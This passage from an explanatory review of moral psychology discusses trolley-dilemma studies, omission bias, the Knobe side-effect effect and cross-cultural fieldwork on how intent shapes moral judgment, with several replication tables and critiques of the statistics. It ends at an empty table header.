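Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated the experiments on personal force in 45 countries on all inhabited continents. They grouped the countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. In all three, people judged the sacrifice more harshly when it involved personal force. In the Western cluster, as in the original experiments, personal force mattered more when the harm was a means rather than a side effect. In the Eastern and Southern clusters, the evidence for this interaction was inconclusive because it depended on which participants the researchers excluded.

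This leaves open whether the interaction is universal. The study also found no strong association between a country's individualism or collectivism and its answers.

Peer reviewers assessed the plan for this replication before the researchers collected any data. The plan gave the original effects as 0.46 standard deviations for personal force and 0.47 for harm as a means versus a side effect. Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* records several objections to the plan. One reviewer pointed out that the eight proposed stories were all trolley problems, so a difference between countries might reflect how people understand this one kind of story rather than how they think about force or means in general. The editors asked for additional scenarios.

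Greene worried more that participants already knew the trolley problem. Few members of the public had heard of it when his group ran the original experiments, but it has since appeared in television comedies, popular books and internet jokes. In a recent experiment in his laboratory, 60% of online participants said they had seen such a dilemma before. Someone who reads the version in which a switch opens a trapdoor may remember the version in which the man is pushed, decide that using a switch can't make killing him acceptable, and judge the two cases alike. People tend to disown the influence of physical directness when they notice it, so familiarity should reduce the difference between their judgments of pushing and of pulling a lever. Familiarity is therefore unlikely to explain why personal force had an effect in every cluster, though it might have hidden a weaker effect such as the interaction.

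Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) compared all three classic cases in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*. In every country, people were most willing to accept the sacrifice in the switch case, less willing in the loop case and least willing in the footbridge case. The proportion who accepted each sacrifice varied considerably between countries.

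We would expect that ordering if people everywhere object to using someone as a means and object more when it involves a push. But approval may be lower for loop than for switch partly because the track is more complicated, which lowered approval in Oscar's case even though the death remained a side effect. The consistent ordering therefore supports the claim that people in all these countries look beyond the number of deaths more strongly than it supports the claim that they share one particular principle.

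### Beckoning someone onto the track

The philosopher Peter Railton (2017) questioned whether features such as pushing matter in themselves. He proposed that people judge an act by building a mental model of the situation, including what the act would lead to and what it would reveal about the agent. His evidence included new trolley cases in which the agent beckons the victim onto the track. If people condemn beckoning as much as pushing, muscular force can't be the reason they condemn pushing.

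In *To beckon or not to beckon*, McHugh, Francis and colleagues (2024) found a serious confound in these stories, another difference between them that could affect people's answers. A preregistered pilot study indicated that this difference had probably influenced Railton's results. The researchers then repeated and extended his study with new materials and larger, more diverse samples. People's judgments were affected both by whether the harm involved direct personal force and by whether it was a means or a side effect.

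Railton's broader idea could still be right, since a willingness to shove someone to their death may reveal something about a person that a willingness to pull a lever does not. But the beckoning cases are no longer good evidence that physical force is irrelevant.

### Rules or emotional reactions

John Mikhail, a legal scholar and co-author of the 2007 study, explains the trolley judgments by analogy with grammar. Speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, because they analyse its structure unconsciously. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) develop the same comparison, starting from Noam Chomsky's idea that humans have a specialised faculty for language.

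On Mikhail's account, an observer first turns a story into an action plan, a structure of acts and effects leading to the agent's goal. The observer then applies rules to this structure, including a prohibition on intentional battery (striking someone without consent) and the principle of double effect. The plans for the two loop cases look like this:

| Agent | Path from the act to the goal | Effect off the path |
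|---|---|---|
| Ned | Throws switch → train hits man → train slows → five escape | None |
| Oscar | Throws switch → train hits object → train slows → five escape | Train also hits man |

The collision with the man is a step in Ned's plan, so Ned commits intentional battery. In Oscar's plan, the collision is a side effect, which the rule may permit because the act saves more people than it kills. The observer considers the number of deaths only after working out whether the collision is a step in the plan or a side effect.

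This account explains why people can distinguish Ned from Oscar without being able to say how. But 56% approved of what Ned did, which a strict prohibition on intentional battery should have led them to condemn. Some of them may not have noticed that the man's body was essential to the plan, or the prohibition may be only one consideration among several. The account also has trouble explaining why participants rated Frank's push more than a point worse than Evan's lever, since Frank and Evan use the man in the same way.

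Joshua Greene's explanation distinguished "personal" from "impersonal" harm. He proposed that the thought of harming someone up close triggers an emotional reaction against it, while the thought of throwing a switch does not, leaving people freer to compare how many would die. This became part of a dual-process theory, in which automatic emotional responses compete with slower, controlled reasoning. *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Greene, Morelli and colleagues, 2007) tested the theory by giving people a second mental task while they judged moral dilemmas.

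Hauser and colleagues point out that the loop cases are a problem for an explanation based only on personal harm. Ned and Oscar throw the same kind of switch, so both acts are impersonal, and under that explanation people should judge them alike.

Greene later accepted another criticism, by McGuire and colleagues, that overturned his interpretation of the reaction times in his early experiments. He argued that the dual-process theory survived because it does not depend on dividing dilemmas into personal and impersonal ones. His 2009 experiments moved further from that division by tying the effect of force to the agent's plan. By then the two accounts had more in common than the original dispute suggested. An observer has to work out whether the man is a means before a push can have a special effect, and this requires some analysis of the plan, whatever part emotion plays afterwards. *Our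 multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) is subtitled "Towards a consensus view".

### Why omissions and side effects seem less bad

These judgments could also come from something other than a moral rule against using people as a means. People may have a general tendency to see means as more intentional than side effects, and acts as more causal than omissions. This tendency would affect what they count as causing and intending harm, so a simple rule such as "it is wrong to cause harm intentionally" would produce the same judgments.

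Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, tested this by removing the moral stakes from moral dilemmas. In one original story, Ed is rushing five sick people to hospital, and a cord trailing from his car knocks a climber off a cliff. In the harmless version, Ed is late for the theatre and the cord knocks a rock off the cliff. In the matching omission stories, Jack could slow down so that the cord would stop the climber or the rock from falling, but he drives on.

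The harmless versions matter because moral disapproval may affect the answers, as with the professor who took the pen. People are also more likely to call a side effect of a chairman's decision intentional when it harms the environment than when it helps it. Nobody disapproves of knocking a rock off a cliff, so disapproval cannot produce a difference there. Twenty people judged the harmless versions on seven-point scales. The table shows how much more causal or intentional they found the first item in each pair.

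| Comparison | Cause | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Act against omission | 1.99 | 0.69 |
| Means against side effect | −0.05 | 1.15 |
| Contact against no contact | 0.15 | −0.05 |

Only the gaps of 1.99, 0.69 and 1.15 were statistically significant. Acting makes someone seem much more of a cause of the result, and makes the result seem somewhat more intentional. Using something as a means also makes the result seem more intentional, but does not make the person seem more of a cause. Physical contact has neither effect, so perceived cause and intent cannot explain why people judge a shove harshly. Cushman and Young suggest that emotion may be the reason.

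A second experiment, with 500 people, tested whether these differences carry over into moral judgment. In the story, a burglar is running from a police officer when a barrel hits a bystander. The burglar either knocks the barrel himself or fails to stop it from falling. The officer has to either stop and help the bystander (harm as a means) or dive out of the way of the barrel, which also hits the bystander (harm as a side effect). Other versions describe a failed attempt or an accident. The next table shows how much more wrong people judged acts than omissions, and harm as a means than harm as a side effect.

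| Version | Act against omission | Means against side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harm expected and caused | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Accident | 0.32 | −0.39 |
| Failed attempt | −0.29 | 0.67 |

If omissions seem less bad than acts because the agent seems less of a cause, the difference should disappear when no harm occurs, and it did. If side effects seem less bad than harm used as a means because the agent seems to intend them less, that difference should disappear in accidents, where he doesn't intend any harm, and it did too. Both differences even reversed slightly, which the theory does not predict. All the effects were small, perhaps because people have little sympathy for a burglar who hurts a bystander to escape.

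The third experiment relied on Cushman's earlier finding that causation matters more to punishment than to wrongness. If so, the gap between acts and omissions should be larger when people judge punishment. The gap was 1.34 points for punishment and 0.97 for wrongness, and was larger for punishment in all six pairs. The gap between means and side effects hardly differed between the two judgments (0.27 and 0.34). Cushman and Young acknowledge that the result for acts and omissions may instead have arisen because participants were following American law, which punishes harmful acts more often than harmful omissions.

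Together, the experiments support the idea that people excuse omissions mainly because they see less causation in them, and side effects mainly because they see less intention. The evidence is indirect, and the most important experiment, which used the harmless stories, had only 20 participants in each condition. The idea doesn't entirely replace Mikhail's account, because people still have to work out which effects lie on the path to the agent's goal before they can judge some effects more intentional than others.

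### Replications with lies, livers and zoo animals

Omission bias is the preference for harmful omissions over harmful acts. Spranca, Minsk and Baron found it in everyday situations in a 1991 experiment, but their participants compared several versions of each story, and critics doubted that the effect would appear if each participant saw only one. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) reports a preregistered replication in which 313 Americans each read one ending per story.

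In the first story, John, a tennis player, knows that his opponent, Ivan, is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. John either recommends the dressing or says nothing when Ivan orders it. In the second, a witness either tells the police that the wrong driver caused an accident or keeps quiet. Participants judged the act more immoral than the omission by 0.45 standard deviations in the first story and 0.47 in the second. They also awarded the victim more compensation after an act than after an omission.

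The effect therefore does not depend on comparing versions side by side. However, these stories do not isolate omission perfectly. Ellen lies when she acts and only stays silent when she doesn't, so some of the extra condemnation may be for lying.

To measure "causality" in the replication, Jamison and colleagues asked whether John "understood that his behavior would affect Ivan in the way that it did". This question is about what John knew, not how much he contributed to Ivan's stomach ache. Acts scored higher than omissions by only 0.21 to 0.27 standard deviations on this question, but by 0.28 to 0.58 on intent. These results provide little evidence about whether people excuse omissions because they see less causation, so they do not clearly contradict Cushman and Young.

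Similar evidence about side effects comes from outside the trolley cases. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* (Ziano, Wang and colleagues, 2021) repeated part of a 2002 study by Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron. The new participants were 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 people online in the United States, and both groups tended to consider direct harm worse than indirect harm. The researchers estimated the effect at 0.46 to 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.70 in the original study, but among the Americans it was only 0.24 in one story and 0.36 in the other.

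Only one of those stories clearly contrasts a means with a side effect. In it, a zookeeper can stop a parasite either by poisoning the animals in which it breeds or by poisoning the parasite with a substance that also wipes out the same number of species. In the other story, a hospital official wants to keep a former alcoholic from getting the next liver transplant. He can lower the man's priority score or raise everyone else's. His aim is the same in both versions, but they differ in how directly he acts on the man's score. People still preferred the indirect route. Some of the effect that researchers attribute to the difference between means and side effects may therefore come from a more general dislike of acting directly on the victim.

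### Real mice

All these results come from imaginary cases. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets (2018) gave people what looked like a real choice. A machine was about to give five mice an electric shock, and participants could press a button to shock one other mouse instead. The machine did not actually shock any mice. People's answers to a set of hypothetical dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button. Participants who faced the mice were also more willing to press it than those who only imagined the situation.

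This is a serious objection to using trolley dilemmas to forecast behaviour. It matters less for research on how people judge others, since someone may press a button and still think it wrong, or refuse to press it and still think it permissible for someone else. Hauser and colleagues likewise said they were studying judgment, not conduct. The mouse experiment also tested only harm as a side effect, as in Denise's switch case, so it cannot show whether people would treat harm as a means differently if the victim were in front of them.

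## Why harmful side effects are called intentional and helpful ones are not

The vice-president of a company proposes a new programme to the chairman of the board that will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. Did the chairman harm the environment intentionally?

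The philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park this question and published their answers in 2003. Of those who read the story, 82% said yes. Others read a version in which the programme helps the environment and the chairman doesn't care about that either, and 77% of them said he did not help the environment intentionally. Only 78 people took part, but the pattern became famous as the Knobe effect, or side-effect asymmetry.

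In both versions, the chairman expects the effect but doesn't want it, and it is a side effect because his plan would make money without it. He acts unintentionally both times under Malle and Nelson's five conditions, which include wanting the outcome, but he intends the result both times under the Australian criminal code, which requires only that he is aware of what will happen. Most people's answers fit neither definition, because they change with whether the effect is good or bad.

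This asymmetry is a problem for the simple account in which an observer first works out what the agent intended and then uses that to decide how bad the act was. If the observer's view of the effect already influences whether it seems intentional, the judgment of intent depends partly on the moral judgment it is supposed to inform.

### A random sample of people in Germany

People in a New York park may not be typical of people elsewhere. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) used a random sample of people living in private households in Germany. They added a slightly shortened chairman story to a national survey and analysed answers from 2,295 people, each of whom read one version. People rated how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, from 1 to 6, and then said whether he had acted intentionally.

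| | Harm | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Called the effect intentional | 90.5% | 7.5% |
| Average blame or praise | 5.18 | 2.44 |
| Average among those who said "intentional" | 5.34 | 3.90 |
| Average among those who said "not intentional" | 3.70 | 2.32 |

The share of participants who called the side effect intentional differed by 83 percentage points between the harm and help versions, compared with 59 in Knobe's study, and 92.5% said the chairman had not helped intentionally. Earlier researchers had often found that judgments of intention were associated with blame but hardly with praise. In this study, they were associated with both to almost the same degree, about 1.6 points.

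The 110 people who denied that the harm was intentional still gave the chairman a good deal of blame. Their average blame rating of 3.70 was close to the praise he got from people who thought he had helped on purpose.

The gap between harm and help varied across groups, after adjustment for their other characteristics. It was 20 points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among people with no migration background, though still large. The immigrants' German-born children did not differ significantly from the rest of the population. Among people in managerial positions, the gap was 11 points larger. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues suggest that managers may find it easier to see the decision from the chairman's point of view.

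The gap was also about 5 points larger among women, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level, and a simpler model that kept only the strongest predictors did not include gender. The evidence that women blamed the chairman for the harm more than men did is much stronger. None of the five personality traits in the survey, such as extraversion or agreeableness, predicted whether people called the effect intentional.

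These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for making so many of them, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the effect almost certainly has no single true explanation. That goes beyond their evidence, because one psychological process could produce gaps of different sizes if groups differ in how bad they think pollution is or how well they know the German word for "intentionally".

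### Replications and a reversal

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) used preregistered plans to try to replicate 28 published findings, including the one from the chairman study. It drew on 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories, and tested each finding in about half of its samples. FORRT's database of replications, in its entry *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, puts the asymmetry at 1.75 standard deviations in the replication, compared with 1.45 in the original study. That is an unusually large effect for psychology.

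Klein and colleagues saw little difference, on average across the 28 findings, between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and others. An individual finding could still differ between them, and a smaller study suggests that this one might.

In *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures*, Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017) changed the story to one about farming. A leader approves a policy that will increase a community's profits and also either damage or improve the local environment. The leader was a chief executive for some groups and a village high chief for others. Participants in the United States and South Korea showed the usual asymmetry, as did Mexican workers on a coffee plantation. The asymmetry was weaker and not clearly significant in Honduras, in Costa Rica and among Guatemalan migrants on the same plantation.

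In Samoa the pattern was reversed. People were more likely to say that the chief had helped intentionally than that he had harmed intentionally. The difference in Vanuatu was in the same direction, but it was not significant (p = .096).

Participants in Samoa and Vanuatu read both versions, so Robbins and colleagues could also count how many changed their answer. By the paper's percentages, 37 Samoans did, and 27 of them called only the help intentional. In Vanuatu, 28 people changed their answer, and 18 of them called only the help intentional. Robbins and colleagues report both results as significant at the 1% level, but a standard two-sided binomial test gives a p-value of about .19 for a split of 18 to 10. The evidence for the reversal is therefore good in Samoa but weak in Vanuatu.

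The reversal seems to depend on the leader's rank. When the story was about a chief, 92% of Samoans and 89% of people in Vanuatu said he had helped intentionally. For a commoner, the figures fell to 42% and 56%. Rank made no difference to whether they called the harm intentional. The word "chief" cannot explain the reversal on its own, because 56 American students who read about a high chief gave the usual answers (82% for harm and 14% for help). Robbins and colleagues suspect that deference matters, since blaming a chief has consequences in a small society with a strict hierarchy. The Costa Rican villagers also read about a chief and did not show the reversal, but there were only 21 of them.

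Rank had some effect on Americans too. The share who called the harm intentional fell from 92% to about 52% when the decision-maker was a co-worker instead of a chief executive. The 92% figure comes from only 12 people.

Evidence about India is mixed. Robbins and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which Hindi-speaking students at two American universities showed the usual asymmetry, and a 2017 study in which participants in India showed the reverse.

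### The Iranian colonel

In *Examining the reliability of Knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh (2025) reports that the asymmetry did not appear in any of 16 new stories read by 416 Iranian students. In each story, a colonel at the front chooses a battle plan in order to save his own life, to die, to save his comrades or to kill the enemy. His deputy warns him that, as a side effect, either the colonel or his comrades will win a medal or be disgraced, and the colonel says he doesn't care. Twenty-six students read each story and said whether the colonel had brought about the side effect intentionally.

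The paper's two statistical tests compare the Iranian answers with Knobe's figures from New York, where 82% called the harmful side effect intentional and 23% called the helpful one intentional. Both results were significant, which shows that the Iranian percentages differ from the American ones. Neither test compares harm with help, so the results don't show that the asymmetry is absent.

That comparison is possible from the paper's own counts. The table shows how many of the 26 readers of each story said "intentionally".

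| Colonel's aim | He is disgraced | He wins a medal | Comrades are disgraced | Comrades win medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To save his own life | 11 | 7 | 15 | 8 |
| To die | 13 | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| To save his comrades | 12 | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| To kill the enemy | 18 | 11 | 14 | 14 |

More people called the disgrace intentional than the matching medal in seven of the eight pairs, and the eighth was a tie. People called the harm intentional in 105 of 208 answers (50%) and the help intentional in 73 of 208 (35%). A two-proportion test gives a p-value of about .002 for this gap. These counts do not reproduce the test values printed in the paper, so its statistics need checking.

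The study provides evidence of a much weaker asymmetry in the usual direction. It could be weaker because of the country, but it could as easily be because of the stories. Sacrificing one's honour to save one's comrades is very different from polluting for profit. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give Iranians the chairman story or Americans the colonel story.

### Moral evaluation as part of the concept

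Knobe's own explanation is that moral evaluation is part of how people ordinarily understand intentional action. On this view, people who call the harm intentional are using the word correctly and mean what they say. Their answers would also show that philosophers were wrong to assume the concept describes only a state of mind.

If this is right, other ordinary concepts for describing minds might show similar asymmetries, and they do. Robbins and colleagues list studies that found an asymmetry when they asked people whether the chairman decided to harm or help the environment, was in favour of it, believed it would happen or desired it.

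Another question is whether a side effect has to be morally bad, or just bad, to be called intentional. Hernández-Conde and Vicente (2025), in *Assessing the Knobe Effect in Autistic and Non-Autistic Individuals*, gave 99 autistic and 99 non-autistic adults the chairman story and two new ones. In one, a mayor installs modern street furniture that makes the city look better or worse overall. In the other, a candidate uses an argument that gives voters a right or wrong idea of the economy. Both characters say they care only about their main goal.

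| Side effect | Group | Intentional when bad | Intentional when good | Disapproved when bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the environment | Autistic | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| On the environment | Non-autistic | 82% | 12% | 94% |
| On voters' beliefs | Autistic | 87% | 53% | 62% |
| On voters' beliefs | Non-autistic | 74% | 26% | 83% |
| On the city's looks | Autistic | 85% | 31% | 27% |
| On the city's looks | Non-autistic | 65% | 34% | 52% |

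The asymmetry appeared in all three stories and in both groups, so it does not require harm as serious as pollution. Among non-autistic people, it was largest for the environment and smallest for the city's looks, and they ranked the stories in the same order for disapproval. This suggests that any bad effect can seem intentional and that worse effects seem more so.

Differences between the groups are hard to interpret because the autistic participants were native English speakers from a paid online panel, while the others were volunteers at Spanish universities who read the stories in English. Hernández-Conde and Vicente also had 39 other people sort stories by whether an effect was a means or a side effect, and they got 24% of the answers wrong. Some readers who call a side effect intentional may therefore think the agent needed it to reach the goal.

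### Indifference compared with a default

In 2009, Dean Pettit and Knobe made this idea more precise. They proposed that attitudes to an outcome range from strong opposition to strong support, and that people call an effect intentional if the agent's attitude is far enough towards support. How far is enough depends on the attitude they expect a decent person to have, just as a temperature that is cold for coffee can be warm for beer. People expect a decent person to oppose harming the environment, so a chairman who doesn't mind the harm seems favourable enough to it for them to call it intentional. They also expect a decent person to welcome helping the environment, so a chairman who is indifferent to helping doesn't seem favourable enough for them to call the help intentional.

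The account implies that the harm should seem less intentional if the chairman deeply regretted it, because his attitude would then be closer to the default. In six studies, Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle (2010) found that judgments of intentionality followed changes in how much the agent wanted the effect, for both moral and non-moral actions. This fits the default account, but it fits equally well with the older view that people call an effect intentional only if the agent desired it, which is the conclusion Guglielmo and Malle draw.

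The reversal in Samoa is harder to explain this way. Samoans who call a chief's indifferent help intentional would have to expect chiefs to be at least slightly opposed to helping the environment, but Robbins and colleagues note that the environment was a moral concern in every culture they studied. Knobe has since proposed that moral considerations affect which alternative possibilities people regard as relevant, which is close to how he explains the case of the professor who took the last pen. This proposal may better explain the effect of rank, if people imagine different alternatives for a chief and for a commoner.

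### Blame as a distortion

Alicke and others think the asymmetry is a mistake of the kind Alicke's culpable control model describes. On this view, people call the harm intentional to justify blaming the chairman. They have no reason to blame him when the side effect is helpful, so they judge that case correctly.

Judgments of blame and intention rise together in the German survey, but they would whichever came first. The street furniture case is a better test. Among autistic participants, 85% said the mayor had made the city uglier intentionally, but only 27% disapproved of his decision. At least 58% therefore called the effect intentional without expressing any disapproval to justify.

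Anger at the chairman may enlarge the asymmetry without causing it. The asymmetry also occurs in people whose emotional responses are impaired by damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, so a normal emotional reaction doesn't seem necessary for it. But Hernández-Conde and Vicente cite a 2019 study that found a smaller asymmetry in people who have trouble identifying their own emotions.

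### Knowledge and broken norms

People may take the question to be about what the chairman knew. When Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski (2007) asked participants to explain their answers, those who called the effect intentional tended to mention that the chairman knew it would happen, while those who said it was not intentional tended to mention his motive.

Knowledge alone can't explain the difference, because the vice-president tells the chairman about the effect in both versions. James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter also found in 2010 that people agree more strongly that the chairman knew the programme would harm the environment than that he knew it would help. Other researchers have found the same asymmetry in judgments of what an agent remembers or is aware of. An explanation based on knowledge therefore has to account for why judgments of knowledge seem to depend on the outcome.

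One suggestion is that people think bad effects are more likely to follow than good ones, even when the story describes them in the same words. A reader who doubts that the programme will help the environment has reason to doubt that the chairman knew it would. This would resemble the bathtub experiment, in which the child's death made the danger seem greater.

Richard Holton (2010) explains the difference through norms. He argues that people break a norm intentionally if they break it knowingly, but follow one intentionally only if it guides them, and the chairman is guided only by profit. Similarly, a driver who knowingly exceeds the speed limit is speeding intentionally, but a driver kept under the limit by slow traffic is not obeying it intentionally. On this account, the asymmetry is not an error, and explaining it requires no special role for moral badness, because norms can concern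 anything, including how a city looks.

The colonel's story provides a rough test of Holton's account, though it was not designed for that purpose. Disgracing one's comrades breaks a norm more clearly than disgracing oneself, so on Holton's account more people should call it intentional. But 51 of 104 readers called it intentional when the colonel disgraced his comrades, compared with 54 of 104 when he disgraced himself. With so few readers per story, this counts only slightly against the account.

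### Whether people are only voicing censure

Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman (2004) argued that people say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally because answering "no" would sound like an excuse, even though they do not believe the harm was intentional. If someone asks whether a man broke a window on purpose and the reply is just "No", the listener may conclude that he is not to blame. On this account, the asymmetry should disappear when people can condemn the chairman in another way.

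Several attempts to eliminate this asymmetry failed before Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood reported a success in 2021. They asked people whether they agreed that the chairman harmed the environment knowingly but not intentionally, and that he is morally responsible and should be blamed. People agreed with this about as much as others agreed that he didn't help the environment intentionally. Lindauer and Southwood concluded that people were willing to deny that the harm was intentional once they could condemn the chairman strongly enough.

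In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler point out that people can agree with a long sentence without agreeing with every part of it, and that a participant who wanted to blame the chairman had no other sentence to endorse. They therefore ran three experiments in which people could condemn him without having to deny that he acted intentionally.

In the first experiment, 67 people ranked four statements that combined the two claims in every possible way. Two of the statements said the chairman had acted knowingly and deserved blame, and differed only in whether he had also acted intentionally. About two thirds ranked the one saying he had acted intentionally above the one denying it. In the third experiment, 54 people first rated whether the chairman was responsible and blameworthy, and then whether he had harmed the environment intentionally. Most agreed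 with both, and nobody who called him responsible and blameworthy denied that he had acted intentionally.

In the second experiment, fifty people rated all four statements, and half of them agreed with two contradictory ones: that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and knowingly, and that he harmed it knowingly but not intentionally. They agreed with the first statement as much as other people who saw it alone, so the chance to condemn him in other words made no visible difference.

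Sytsma and colleagues disagree among themselves about why so many people accepted apparent opposites. One possibility is that "intentionally" has two senses. In the narrow sense, the agent must want the effect or use it as a means, so the chairman did not act intentionally. In the broad sense, the agent need only act knowingly in a way that deserves blame, so the chairman did act intentionally. The word "but" may lead readers to adopt the narrow sense by contrasting "intentionally" with "knowingly".

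This idea would also help explain Guglielmo and Malle's last two studies, in which people who could choose among several descriptions of the chairman's act rarely chose "intentionally" and distinguished it from "knowingly". In the ranking experiment, both leading statements said that he acted knowingly, so people did not have to choose between the two words.

The three experiments are small, and their participants had come to a website for a free personality test. The German survey supports their conclusion, because it asked about blame first. Nearly 62% of those who called the harm intentional had already given the chairman the most severe blame on the scale. Some people may have called the harm intentional in order to censure him, but that doesn't look like the main explanation.

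### Intent as an input to moral judgment

The asymmetry does not undermine the finding that intent affects moral judgment. It arises when people compare a bad effect with a good one, but Jenny's belief and desire changed how people judged the same burn, so a difference in how they view harms and benefits cannot explain that result.

Cushman also never asked readers whether Jenny acted "intentionally". This matters most for harm that the agent expects but does not want, as in the chairman's case. Such harm does not count as intended here, although nine in ten Germans would call it intentional. Replacing belief and desire with the single word "intentional" puts the chairman in the same category as a man who pollutes a river out of spite.

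Using participants' judgments of intention to explain how much they blame raises a more serious problem, because those judgments may themselves depend on how bad participants think the harm was. In the German survey, people who called the harm intentional gave 1.6 points more blame, but some of that difference may have arisen because people who thought worse of the harm were more likely to call it intentional. The outcome could then affect blame both directly and by making the act seem more deliberate. The second effect appears to be minor in at least one case, since perceived intention explained very little of the extra condemnation of Garmess for shooting a friend.

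Researchers can avoid the ambiguity in "intentionally" by asking separately what an agent knew and what he wanted. But people's answers to these questions also shift with the outcome. Researchers can limit this effect by stating the agent's knowledge and desires in the story, as Cushman did.

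## Fieldwork on intent across societies

Almost everyone in the experiments so far grew up with laws that separate murder from accidental death, and may have learned from those laws to excuse accidents. For *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues took one set of stories to ten communities on six continents. Eight were small-scale societies, whose members live mainly by hunting and gathering, herding, fishing or growing their own food. They included the Himba, herders in Namibia, and the villagers of Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, in rural Ukraine.

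### Four wrongs in ten societies

Each of the 322 participants heard four stories, each about a man committing a different wrong: hitting someone in a crowded market, taking another person's bag, putting insecticide in the community's water or eating a forbidden food.

Every story had four versions. In one, the character acts on purpose, and in another he acts by accident, such as taking someone else's bag because it looks like his own. The other two versions don't mention his intentions. One gives him a reason to do the act, such as having seen expensive things in the bag, and the other gives him a reason not to, such as having seen that it contains nothing of value.

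Participants rated how bad the act was, whether the man should be punished or rewarded, and whether others would think him a good or bad person. The three ratings were correlated, whereas ratings of wrongness and punishment had diverged in Cushman's experiments. This difference may be because here the same people answered every question about a story.

Giving the man a motive changed the ratings about as much as saying he acted on purpose. Barrett and colleagues therefore pooled the two as "high intent", and pooled accidents with acts he had a reason to avoid as "low intent". Their results thus combine intentions stated in the story with intentions listeners had to infer.

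The effect of high intent is given as an odds ratio, which is easy to misread as a ratio of percentages. If 20% of listeners rate a low-intent act "bad" or worse, the odds of that rating are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 5 raises the odds to 1.25, which corresponds to 56% of listeners, slightly less than triple the original share.

| Wrong | High intent multiplies the odds of a harsher rating by | A share of 20% would become |
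|---|---|---|
| All four together | 5 | 56% |
| Theft | 20 | 83% |
| Poisoning the water | 7 | 64% |
| Eating a forbidden food | 1.5 | 27% |

(The last column is worked out from the odds.)

The effect for food was not quite significant (p = .055). Barrett and colleagues connect this with the smaller role of intent in Western judgments of purity, but some listeners may not have minded what the man ate, in which case a good excuse could not make their ratings any milder. In Los Angeles the food was dog meat, and people rated eating it as roughly neutral whether or not he knew what it was.

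Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no significant overall effect among the Yasawans or the Himba, and little or none among the Hadza, another small-scale society, when the wrong was theft or poisoning. People across the ten societies considered those two wrongs the most harmful, so the small or absent effect does not mean the Hadza thought them trivial.

The statistical model also estimates that high intent would multiply the odds by between 3 and 8 in about two thirds of societies. Ten societies are too few to measure this variation between societies precisely, but the range suggests that they differ mostly in how much intent matters, and that Yasawa is unusual.

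### Excuses for hitting someone

A second set of stories gave a man who hits someone one of five possible excuses.

| Excuse | What happens | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | The other man attacks him | Accepted everywhere, and even praised in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa |
| Necessity | He has to reach a bucket to put out a fire | Accepted everywhere, and even praised in Storozhnitsa |
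| Mistake of fact | He steps into what he thinks is a fight, but the men are playing | Accepted in some societies, but not on Yasawa |
| Insanity | He has a history of mental illness | Accepted in some societies, but not on Yasawa |
| Different moral beliefs | He thinks it is good to hit a weak person to toughen him up | Accepted nowhere |

"Everywhere" here means nine societies. *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment* (Curtin, Barrett and colleagues, 2020) reports that nobody collected these answers from the Himba.

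Barrett and colleagues distinguish two versions of the claim that intent matters universally. The strong version is that people in all societies consider an agent's reasons in most moral judgments, especially about harm. The weak version is that reasons play some part in moral judgment in every society, though that part may vary between societies. They reject the strong version. They accept the weak one, partly because people in every society studied accepted self-defence and necessity as reasons to judge an act less harshly.

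Those two excuses may not show that people considered what the man believed, because a bystander can see an attacker or a fire and could excuse the blow on that basis alone. A mistaken belief and a mental illness are harder to see, and societies disagreed about those excuses. Still, the pattern is evidence against judgment by outcome alone in all nine societies, since people judged the same blow differently depending on the excuse.

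### Norms against guessing at other minds

In parts of the Pacific, people say that nobody can know what is in another person's mind and that it is improper to speculate about it. Anthropologists call this "opacity of mind". Among the Bosavi of Papua New Guinea, adults correct children who mention someone's feelings, telling them to say that the person is crying rather than sad. Ethnographers report similar norms in Samoa, where the side-effect asymmetry was reversed.

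McNamara, Willard and colleagues, in *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies* (2019), tested whether opacity norms affect moral judgment. They compared 151 Yasawans with 219 Indo-Fijians, whose ancestors came from India as indentured workers, and 561 Americans and Canadians. Yasawans and Indo-Fijians both rely heavily on their families and live under the same government, but only the Yasawans have these norms.

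This study added failed attempts to the intentional harms and accidents used in the 2016 study. On a five-point scale, Yasawans rated a failed attempt 0.20 points less bad than an accident. Indo-Fijians rated it 0.85 points worse, and North Americans 0.50 points worse. The Yasawan ratings therefore follow the order that a rule based on outcomes would predict.

With all four combinations of intent and outcome, it is possible to work out the main effect of each.

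| Group | Badness: intent | Badness: outcome | Punishment: intent | Punishment: outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
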